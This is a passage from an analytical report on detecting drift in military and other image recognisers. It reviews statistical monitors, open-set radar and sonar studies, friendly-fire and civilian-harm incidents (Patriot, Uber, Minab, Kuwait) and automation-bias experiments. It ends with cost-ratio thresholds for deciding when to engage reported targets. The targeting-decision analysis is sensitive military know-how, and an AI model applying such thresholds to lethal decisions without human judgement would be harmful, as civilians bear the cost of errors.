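One of the changes, removing images of one class, is pure prior shift, so the results can be compared directly with theory. Lipton and others proved in 2018 that prior shift always changes the distribution of a classifier's outputs if its confusion matrix can be inverted, but the proof does not give the size of the change. With 10,000 images on each side and the 5% level divided among ten classes, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect a gap of about 2.4 percentage points or more. Removing a tenth of one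 class lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%, which is too little to detect. Removing half lowers it to 5.3%, and removing all of it lowers it to zero. The test should therefore detect about two-thirds of these samples, and it detected 70%.

The proof does not cover noise or rotation, because they change how each class looks, but the method still worked well on both. Rabanser and colleagues do not recommend it as a defence against a determined opponent, who could look for changes that don't affect the class probabilities. The method detected adversarial images in 83% of samples of 1,000 images, but the noise in those images was designed to fool the classifier, not to evade the monitor.

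### Alerts without a loss of accuracy

In two of the tests, the monitors detected a real but harmless change. In the first, Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. The classifier trained on views from 0° to 175° and then received views from 180° to 355°, with no loss of accuracy. Radar networks on ATRNet-STAR lost most of their accuracy after a similar change of direction, though they had trained on a narrower range of views, only a sixth of the circle. An alert for a new viewing direction could therefore accompany either no loss of accuracy or a very large one.

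The second change was accidental. Most researchers treat MNIST's training and test sets as random halves of the same data. The monitors detected a difference between them, which Rabanser and colleagues traced to the digit 6. It leans slightly to the right in the training set and is more open and centred in the test set. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a billion times, but it did not harm the classifier's performance. A monitor for a target recogniser could likewise raise an alert on its first day in service merely because the training images came from different flights.

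Rabanser and colleagues propose a small manual check to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. The classifier that tells old images from new picks out the images it is surest are new, an expert labels them, and the tester measures the recogniser's accuracy on those alone. The researchers report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are images, and that it separated the two kinds of change in their tests. However, the check can greatly underestimate overall accuracy. If snow covers one scene in ten, and the recogniser is correct on 50% of the snowy images and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 90.5%, but a check of the images the classifier is surest are new would give about 50%.

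### A small share of an unseen class

A new type of vehicle will usually make up only a small part of what a recogniser sees. In the previous section's example, the confidence monitor tested by Ackerman and colleagues detected an unseen class of photographs in at least half of the simulated runs only once that class reached 7% of the data. They held out each class in turn, and the table gives the smallest share at which the monitor met the same standard. Near that share, many runs still missed the change.

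| Classifier | Accuracy on known classes | Smallest share detected | Average over held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, digits | 99% | 1–2% | 1.1% |
| Logistic regression, digits | 92% | 2–7% | 4.0% |
| Neural network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 75% | 6–14%, cars never | 8.4%, without cars |

Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a less accurate classifier has noisier confidence scores, which make drift harder to detect. A few low scores are easy to spot when nearly every familiar digit scores close to 1, but not when familiar photographs already score anywhere from 0.4 to 1. A recogniser that is less accurate in new terrain may therefore be harder to monitor there, where monitoring is most needed.

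The monitor never detected cars when the network had trained without them. CIFAR-10 also contains trucks, so the network may have labelled the cars as trucks with its usual confidence, though the paper does not test this explanation. A new armoured vehicle that resembles a known one could go unnoticed for the same reason. Ackerman and colleagues found that classifiers often mislabelled images from a held-out class with high confidence. Such a monitor can also miss images that look unfamiliar to a person. For one digit-recognition network, the monitor consistently detected images of random pixels only when they made up at least 21% of the data.

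### False alerts and gradual change in a stream

Ackerman and colleagues tested monitors that continuously track a classifier's confidence, using thresholds that allow for repeated testing. Each stream began with 1,000 confidence scores for digits the classifier had been trained on, followed by 1,000 scores during which a digit held out of training appeared, either suddenly or in slowly growing numbers. They ran 400 streams for each of eight patterns of change, with a target of 5% false alerts.

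The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two distributions, came close to the target false-alert rate. A version based on Student's t-test gave false alerts in about 10% of streams. That test assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, which may not hold for short samples of confidence scores that bunch near 1. Ordinary t-tests repeated without correction gave false alerts far more than 5% of the time, as theory predicts.

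Even a false-alert rate close to 5% applies only to those first 1,000 scores. The adjusted thresholds keep the chance of a false alert the same at each score, so a 5% chance of at least one false alert in 1,000 scores becomes about 40% in 10,000. A recogniser that examines thousands of objects a day would need a much stricter setting.

The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results for one of the uncorrected tests, which checks every point in the stream where a change might have happened. In 300 runs of the earlier setting, it gave no false alerts and detected the change very late, but in the streams described here it nearly always gave a false alert. Testing that many points without correction should produce frequent false alerts, so the first result is hard to explain.

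With the corrected tests, the monitors eventually raised alerts on most streams. They missed changes more often when the new digit suddenly made up a quarter of the images, or when it made up half of them for a while and then vanished. They took longest to detect gradual changes, but even the slowest of these raised the new digit's share from 0 to 85% within 1,000 images, which is much faster than a seasonal change such as the arrival of autumn.

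The monitors can also show an analyst up to ten suspicious images along with the alert. In many settings, an average of at least 60% of these images showed the held-out digit, enough for a person to see at once what had changed.

### Aerial images from other collections

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, used images closer to those a drone would take. They trained three networks on RESISC45, a collection of aerial images sorted by land use, and tested them on two collections made by other teams, AID and UC Merced. Each test used only the classes that both collections contain.

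| Network | RESISC45 → AID | RESISC45 → UC Merced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 88.2% | 98.2% → 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% → 91.0% | 98.4% → 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 91.5% |

The same change in images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by almost twice as many points as ViT-B/16's, so the harm from a change depends on the model as well as the images. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, so the trial could not show whether a monitor avoids raising an alarm when a change is harmless.

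Almansour and Tonguz ran eight batch tests, four from each of two free software libraries, on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. Power generally rose with window size. When the data changed to UC Merced and the network was ResNet-18, the Cramér–von Mises test detected drift in most windows even at 16 images, whereas a test based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, detected it in few until the windows were larger. The ranking of the tests also varied with the network and the image collection.

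A rough calculation shows that tests on such small windows detect only large shifts. ResNet-18 reduces an image to 512 features. If Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests split a 5% significance level among those features and the reference set is large, an alert with 16 images requires a gap of about 0.56 between the window's and the reference set's cumulative distributions on at least one feature. With 64 images, the required gap is about 0.28. Image collections made by different teams from different sources may well differ by that much.

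The reported detection rate covers only windows of changed images. A monitor that alerted on every window would score 100%, so the strong result at 16 images might reflect real sensitivity or a tendency to alert too easily. Running the same tests on windows of held-out RESISC45 images would show which explanation is right.

The six single-image scores, from a third library, did much worse. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen new image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. The six methods scored between 0.71 and 0.77, where random guessing would give 0.5. With the threshold set so that they classified 95% of one group correctly, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other.

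Such a weak score can still reveal a change when averaged over a batch. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an AUROC of 0.71 means that the average over 16 new images is more than three standard errors above the average for familiar images. But even a score that perfectly separated new images from familiar ones would not single out the errors. ResNet-18 still classified 84% of the UC Merced images correctly, so an analyst who checked every image flagged as new would find about five correct answers for each wrong one.

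The methods needed little computing time on the Nvidia T4 graphics card that Almansour and Tonguz used. The single-image methods took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, and the slowest had the highest AUROC. The speed of the batch tests depended as much on the software as on the statistics. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran faster in one library than in the other, and MMD ran quickly because its library used the graphics card. These timings exclude running the network itself and waiting for a window to fill. A drone that takes one picture a second would need about a minute to fill a 64-image window, so waiting would account for nearly all of the delay.

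Swapping one collection for another is also an easier test than slow seasonal change. The change is complete from the first image, so every image in the window is new, and several things change at once, as Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge. At the Aalborg harbour, the thermal images changed gradually over months, but also every few hours between day and night. A monitor that compared each week with the previous one might miss the whole decline from winter to spring, while one that compared all images with those from February might give an alert on every warm afternoon.

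None of these trials gives the share of alerts that come without a loss of accuracy. In the held-out-class experiments, the recogniser gets every unseen object wrong by design, and the aerial trial contained no harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues included some harmless changes, but they chose their changes to cover a range, so their mix does not show how often a recogniser in service would meet each kind. The closest figures come from Amoukou and colleagues, who found that 2% and 11% of alerts were false when they tested their monitor on tabular data, but that monitor was designed to ignore harmless change.

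### Unknown targets in radar, infrared and sonar

Research on target recognition has concentrated on single images. In *open-set recognition*, the recogniser must name the types it knows and reject everything else as unknown. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trains on seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and adds the other three during testing. The test is fairly demanding because the unknown types include the T-72 tank and the BTR-70 troop carrier, which resemble the known T-62 and BTR-60. Methods that were better at naming known vehicles were also better at rejecting unknown ones, which fits the pattern Ackerman and colleagues found with digits and photographs.

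The correlation may not extend to new places, because accuracy under standard conditions did not predict accuracy in new scenes on ATRNet-STAR. MSTAR also has a weakness as a test of rejection. Shaya identified 73% of its vehicles from a thin frame of ground alone, so a method might reject a T-72 because the ground around it is unfamiliar. It would then also reject a known tank on new ground. Repeating the test with the ground masked would show how much of the score depends on the vehicle. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) also notes that conventional experiments rely on carefully prepared images such as those in MSTAR, and presents its own method as a step towards messier conditions.

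Trials with other sensors follow the same plan. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) uses infrared images of vehicles from DSIAC, an American military collection. It treats five vehicle types as known and three as unknown, at ranges of 1,000 and 3,000 metres. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, separated ships from clutter in satellite photographs and report that two newer methods identified unknown images better than the older OpenMax. For radar, *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition in SAR Targets* (2025) combines the activity of a network's neurons with artificially generated outliers, which can help only to the extent that they resemble what an opponent will bring.

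*Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a survey, reports that sonar data also vary with the make of equipment, the frequency and the surroundings. It describes a trial in which null space analysis, which measures how much of its input a network layer ignores, detected unknown objects better than two other methods. One of these, ReAct, was also among the six single-image methods that did only moderately well on the aerial images.

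Open-set papers often report the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. This makes methods easy to compare, but an operator has to pick a threshold, and a method with a high AUROC can then miss most unknown objects. Suppose that a method has an AUROC of 0.9, that its scores follow a normal distribution, and that the operator accepts false flags on 1% of known objects. The method will flag about 30% of unknown ones. If 10 of 1,000 objects are of an unseen type, the operator gets about 13 flags, of which 3 are correct, and the other 7 unknown objects pass as known. Unknown types also make up a large part of the test set in these trials, often three types out of eight or ten, so overall accuracy would not carry over to a setting where they are rare.

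### A monitor for tanks and people

*Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, by Garcia-Rubio and Heck, describes a monitor developed with researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory. A version of the YOLO detector, trained on thousands of images, marks objects such as tanks and people, and a person corrects its mistakes. The system combines these corrections with the detector's confidence to give a "Drift Avoidance Value" for each kind of object. Adding human corrections is sensible because confidence alone would be a poor guide, as the Air Force recogniser showed.

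The test used 200 images, and the corrections were also used to retrain the detector, whose accuracy rose by 3%. The published abstract reports that the method detected drift, but it gives no false-alert rate or detection delay and does not describe how the 200 images differed from the training data. A test this small could not have measured the false-alert rate or the delay well. An accuracy of 90% on 200 images has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The images would make only ten batches of 20, and even if all ten were free of drift and caused no alert, the true false-alert rate could be as high as 26%.

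It is also unclear how much the monitor relies on confidence and how much on human corrections. If it depends almost entirely on corrections, it will fail wherever nobody can supply them. A larger trial would need to test the monitor with confidence alone, with corrections alone and with both, on images with both harmless and harmful changes.

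## Accident investigations and experiments on human review

A wrong identification usually passes several checkpoints before it harms anyone. A person can reject a recogniser's answer or an older entry in a target database, but if they approve it or fail to step in, an action follows. Accident investigators work backwards from the harm, using logs and witness accounts that outsiders seldom see. They can't establish how often errors get through, because no one investigates the mistakes that reviewers catch.

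### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot surface-to-air missile system twice shot down friendly aircraft. Patriot's computer classified radar tracks by programmed rules. It had no trained model that could go out of date, but the rules could still be wrong for the place where the crews used them.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. On 22 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery crew's display showed the supposed missile heading straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. When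 they received no answer, they fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

The classification criteria did not suit the threat in Iraq. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado starting its descent could satisfy them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

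Several other safeguards failed at the same time. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the board, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile.

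US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors.

In April 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to Central Command findings reported by The Washington Post (2004). Having several people review a track adds little protection if they all rely on similar data and the same classification rules.

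The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The two engagements that hit friendly aircraft give a false-alarm rate of about one in 20,000 sorties. But enemy missiles were so rare that these two errors made up 18% of the eleven American engagements. The sortie count is only a rough denominator, since some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed many.

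The panel judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, though needed against heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for these conditions. The mismatch resembles prior shift, because there were far more friendly aircraft per missile than the design allowed for. But neither the British board nor the panel found that the classifier had become worse over time. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, describes an older fault that did not depend on drift. A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and crews had not learned of it in training.

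Hawley attributes the crews' behaviour to *automation bias*, unwarranted reliance on an automated system, but he warns against blaming the crews, who did what their training and organisation had encouraged. In a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington research centre, he writes that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve. He and the Defense Science Board both wanted operators to have more control over firing, but this would have helped the Tornado only if the Patriot crew had also had other information to check the computer's classification against, such as working IFF codes or a link to headquarters.

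### The Uber test car, 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The report includes a log of how the system classified Herzberg from first detection to impact. No such log is public for any military recogniser. The labels in the first row come from radar, and the rest come from lidar, a laser scanner.

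| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
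| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was moving steadily across the road. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

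The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but it held back any braking for one second as a precaution against braking hard for objects that weren't there. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. It began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at about 39 miles an hour.

Uber's system had never covered a common situation, people crossing roads away from crosswalks. People did this before Uber designed the car, so this case does not involve drift. A monitor comparing recent images with the training data might not have flagged a dark Arizona road as unusual. A monitor that counted label changes for each tracked object could have detected a problem without needing the correct label, although it might also give many false alerts for distant objects whose labels settle as the car approaches.

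The last safeguard was a human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed. She was looking down for most of the final six seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the decline in attention that comes with supervising a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one, so there was no second person who might have noticed that the operator was distracted.

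### An outdated record in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March but had not released the results by mid-October. Officials intended to withhold them until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Most of what the public knows about the American findings therefore comes from unnamed officials.

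The death toll is also unsettled. Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, while ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives 168 students and 14 teachers, or 182 people. Some early figures are internally inconsistent. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites an Iranian announcement of at least 110 dead children, but the breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) noted in March that the United States had confirmed no figure,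 and one journalist it interviewed disputed the Iranian counts. Later counts of the children are closer together, at about 120 to 123.

The school building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall between the school and the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the school had completed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and describes a 2018 image showing a football pitch and play markings. The target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although the school had been visibly separate for about nine years.

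In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database, MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes MIDB as a 1980s system that depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Minab was not the only site with an ageing record, as American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

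The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there, so old imagery alone can't explain the mistake. Newer pictures would have helped only if someone had compared them with the database entry.

The failure is best understood as ageing reference data, because the stored description of the site was not updated when the correct description changed. This resembles concept drift, except that here the change was visible from above. None of these accounts describes an image recogniser mistaking the school for a military building, and nobody has published accuracy scores from before and after a change, so classifier drift has not been shown. A monitor that checked Maven's recognisers for falling accuracy could have worked perfectly and still missed the outdated record.

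A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior commander was at the site. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission judged that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, and found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded the school was the intended point of impact, not hit by a stray missile. The US State Department rejected the findings. The intelligence about a commander could explain why planners chose the site, but not why they failed to recognise it as a school.

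### AI's part in the Minab strike

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on AI in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. For unclear reasons, some staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The two accounts could both be true if staff relied on a check that the software was never meant to perform.

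Critics charge that AI's speed weakened human checking. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left reviewers little time for each. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September raised a similar concern, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI.

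However, speed was not the only reason the checks were weak. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. It is also unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The record had become outdated long before the war, and several human reviews did not correct it. Speed therefore explains more convincingly why nobody caught the error at the end than why it existed, and a slower process based on the same record might have ended in the same strike.

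Some targeting specialists argue that more automation would have prevented the strike. The school operated openly, and software could compare each military record with a public map and send any conflict to a person. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and these have caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. This account is weak evidence because it doesn't include the number of missed errors or false flags.

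Even an imperfect cross-check could save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have an outdated classification, and that the software flags nine of them along with 10% of the other 990. Reviewers would investigate 108 flags, one in twelve of them correct, instead of re-examining all 1,000 records. They would need enough time for each flag, and the tenth outdated record would go unflagged and appear current. Staff who had wrongly assumed that Maven already checked for stale data might trust it even more once the check was added.

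### A missed drone in Kuwait, 2026

The day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. An Army investigation found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure detected the drone and that no alarm sounded, according to a heavily redacted copy described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38, some 20 minutes before the drone struck, a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and many took off their protective gear.

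A human reviewer can reject a false alarm but has nothing to review when the system misses a target. If the all-clear relied on sensors that showed nothing, the people who gave it treated the absence of a detection as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on the probability of detection. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a drone is on its way and the sensors would detect it nine times in ten. An empty screen then lowers the chance to about 2%. If the sensors would detect this kind of drone only three times in ten, an empty screen lowers the chance only to about 15%.

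Investigators identified the weapon as a jet-powered Shahed, according to IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. Detection rules written for propeller-driven drones could fail on faster jets, so drift is plausible, but it has not been shown. The drone may instead have flown below the radar's view or outside the coverage of any suitable sensor, and a better classifier would not have helped in either case.

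The Army concluded that every effort had been made to prevent deaths. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the attack, alleges in a complaint to Congress that the post had no dedicated protection against such drones. His allegation is about planning rather than recognition. If he is right, the more important failure came before any sensor could have detected the drone.

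Port Shuaiba also shows a drawback of the narrower criteria proposed after the Tornado's loss, which protect friendly aircraft but may exclude a weapon that the designers did not expect. How narrow the criteria should be depends on how many friends and enemies are in the sky and how much harm each kind of error would do, both of which can change within a day.

### How often people catch machine errors

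In an experiment, researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong and can count how many people accept them, which accident reports don't allow. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. To measure how readily people deferred, the experiment let participants reconsider their answers after receiving advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system.

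People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias. This bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also made a difference. An introductory course on AI could therefore make some reviewers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. But the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the size of the effect may not be the same for trained military analysts.

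Professional experience improves human review but does not make it reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
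|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong, so a commander could not identify the best reviewers from their record with an accurate recogniser. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The study was small, with five people in that group, and some of the cases may have been hard even without a suggestion.

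More recent work has tested whether training in AI prevents the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered accuracy on them by about 24 points. The errors misled doctors despite their training, but the experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

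In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Some had to correct the errors they found, while others only had to flag them. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because finding an error meant extra work. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured it. The effect of requiring corrections suggests that a target review form that asks for a long justification for each rejection, but only a click for each approval, could increase the number of wrong approvals.

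### Why a good record can hide a decline

Deferring to an accurate recogniser is often sensible, which is partly why reviewers find it hard to notice when the recogniser gets worse. Suppose a recogniser sorts vehicles into military and civilian and is right 98% of the time, while a reviewer working from the image alone is right 84% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 17% of vehicles, and the recogniser is right in nine out of ten of those cases. A reviewer who learns from this experience will stop trusting her own judgement when she disagrees with the recogniser.

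If the recogniser's accuracy then falls to 70%, the reviewer's doubts become useful. She and the recogniser now disagree on about 36% of vehicles, and the recogniser is right in only 31% of those cases. If she still always defers to it, she will be right 70% of the time, less often than if she worked alone. She could notice the change if she recorded her own answer before seeing the recogniser's, because the rate of disagreement would have doubled. If she sees the recogniser's answer first, she may not form an independent opinion to compare with it.

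Attention also suffers when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer checking a good recogniser for occasional mistakes is in a similar position. More frequent errors might make her more attentive again, but probably only if she learns about some of the ones she has missed.

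An automated system's steady performance can make the people supervising it less vigilant. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants carried out two manual flight tasks while an automated system monitored for engine faults. They caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. When watching for faults was their only task, they caught most failures in both conditions. A reviewer who has to coordinate aircraft and answer a radio while checking targets is therefore at greater risk of missing the system's errors than one who only checks targets.

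People do notice some failures. Special operations troops in Somalia found Maven's early software useless and disconnected it. Its errors were frequent and obvious from the start, and it had no record of good performance to make the troops trust it. Users have much less reason to suspect a recogniser that has worked well for a year and then starts to miss one type of vehicle. None of the experiments above reproduced such a slow decline over months, so it is unknown how long trained reviewers would take to notice one.

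Reviewers who defer to a recogniser can also cause monitors that depend on their judgements to underestimate its error rate. If the error rate rises from 5% to 12%, but reviewers accept 80% of the wrong answers, as the inexperienced radiologists did, and reject no correct ones, their records will show a rise from 1% to 2.4%. A cumulative-sum test with an acceptable error rate of 5% would almost never give an alert at that level. A second analyst who labelled a random sample without seeing the recogniser's answers would not have this bias.

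## Deciding what to do after an alert

After an alert, the recogniser may or may not have got worse, and it is still reporting targets. Whether the commander should act on a report depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The action threshold

Consider a choice between engaging a reported target and holding back. Let p be the probability that the identification is right, C_false the cost of engaging something that is not a target, and C_miss the cost of letting a real target go. If correct decisions cost nothing, engaging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Engaging has the lower expected cost only if

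p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a false engagement is than a miss. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%, so the commander should expect more than 20 correct engagements for every wrong one.

The rule requires the true probability at the current base rate, and a recogniser's score equals that probability only if the recogniser is still calibrated. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 1, a wrong engagement carries a loss of 20, and a report scores 96%, which passes the threshold. If 96% of such reports are right, engaging has an expected loss of 0.8, against 0.96 for holding back. If only 60% are right, engaging has an expected loss of 8, against 0.6 for holding back. Engaging on the basis of the score therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.16 in the first case and increases it by 7.4 in the second.

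Because of this imbalance, even a small chance that an alert is real can justify holding fire. Suppose that 96% of these reports are right if the alert is false, but only 60% are if it is real. If q is the probability that the alert is real, a report is right with probability 0.96 − 0.36q, which drops below the threshold once q exceeds about 2%. For a report with a score of 99%, the limit is about 10%. Holding fire for a while after an alert can therefore be worthwhile even if most of the monitor's alerts are false. The limit also depends on how far the commander fears accuracy could fall. If accuracy at a score of 96% might fall only to 90%, q would have to exceed about 13%.

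A commander often has a third choice, to look again. Suppose that a second sensor can settle what the object is, but using it carries a loss of 0.3 because a real target may leave in the meantime. Looking again is then the best choice when p is between 30% and 98.5%. A less reliable second look would be worth taking over a narrower range of p, and one that repeats the first would be worth nothing.

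### How the cost ratio changes

The threshold varies greatly with the task. The ratios in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Cost of a false engagement : cost of a miss | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected military truck beside a school | 100 : 1 | 99% |
| Suspected military truck on an open road | 20 : 1 | 95% |
| Suspected drone approaching a crowded base, no aircraft nearby | 1 : 20 | 4.8% |
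| Possible mine on a path that people will use | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% |

In mine clearance, acting on a report means sending a person or a robot to investigate. A false alarm may waste an hour, whereas a missed mine may kill someone, so the team should investigate even objects that are unlikely to be mines. Underestimating the probability that an object is a mine is more dangerous than overestimating it, which is the reverse of the situation in strike planning. Suppose that missing a mine is 1,000 times as bad as a wasted investigation, and that a recogniser gives an object a 0.05% chance of being a mine, so the team leaves it alone. If the true chance is 2%, the expected harm from leaving the object is about 20 times that from investigating it. A clearance team should therefore worry most about a fall in the probability of detection, and a strike planner about a fall in precision.

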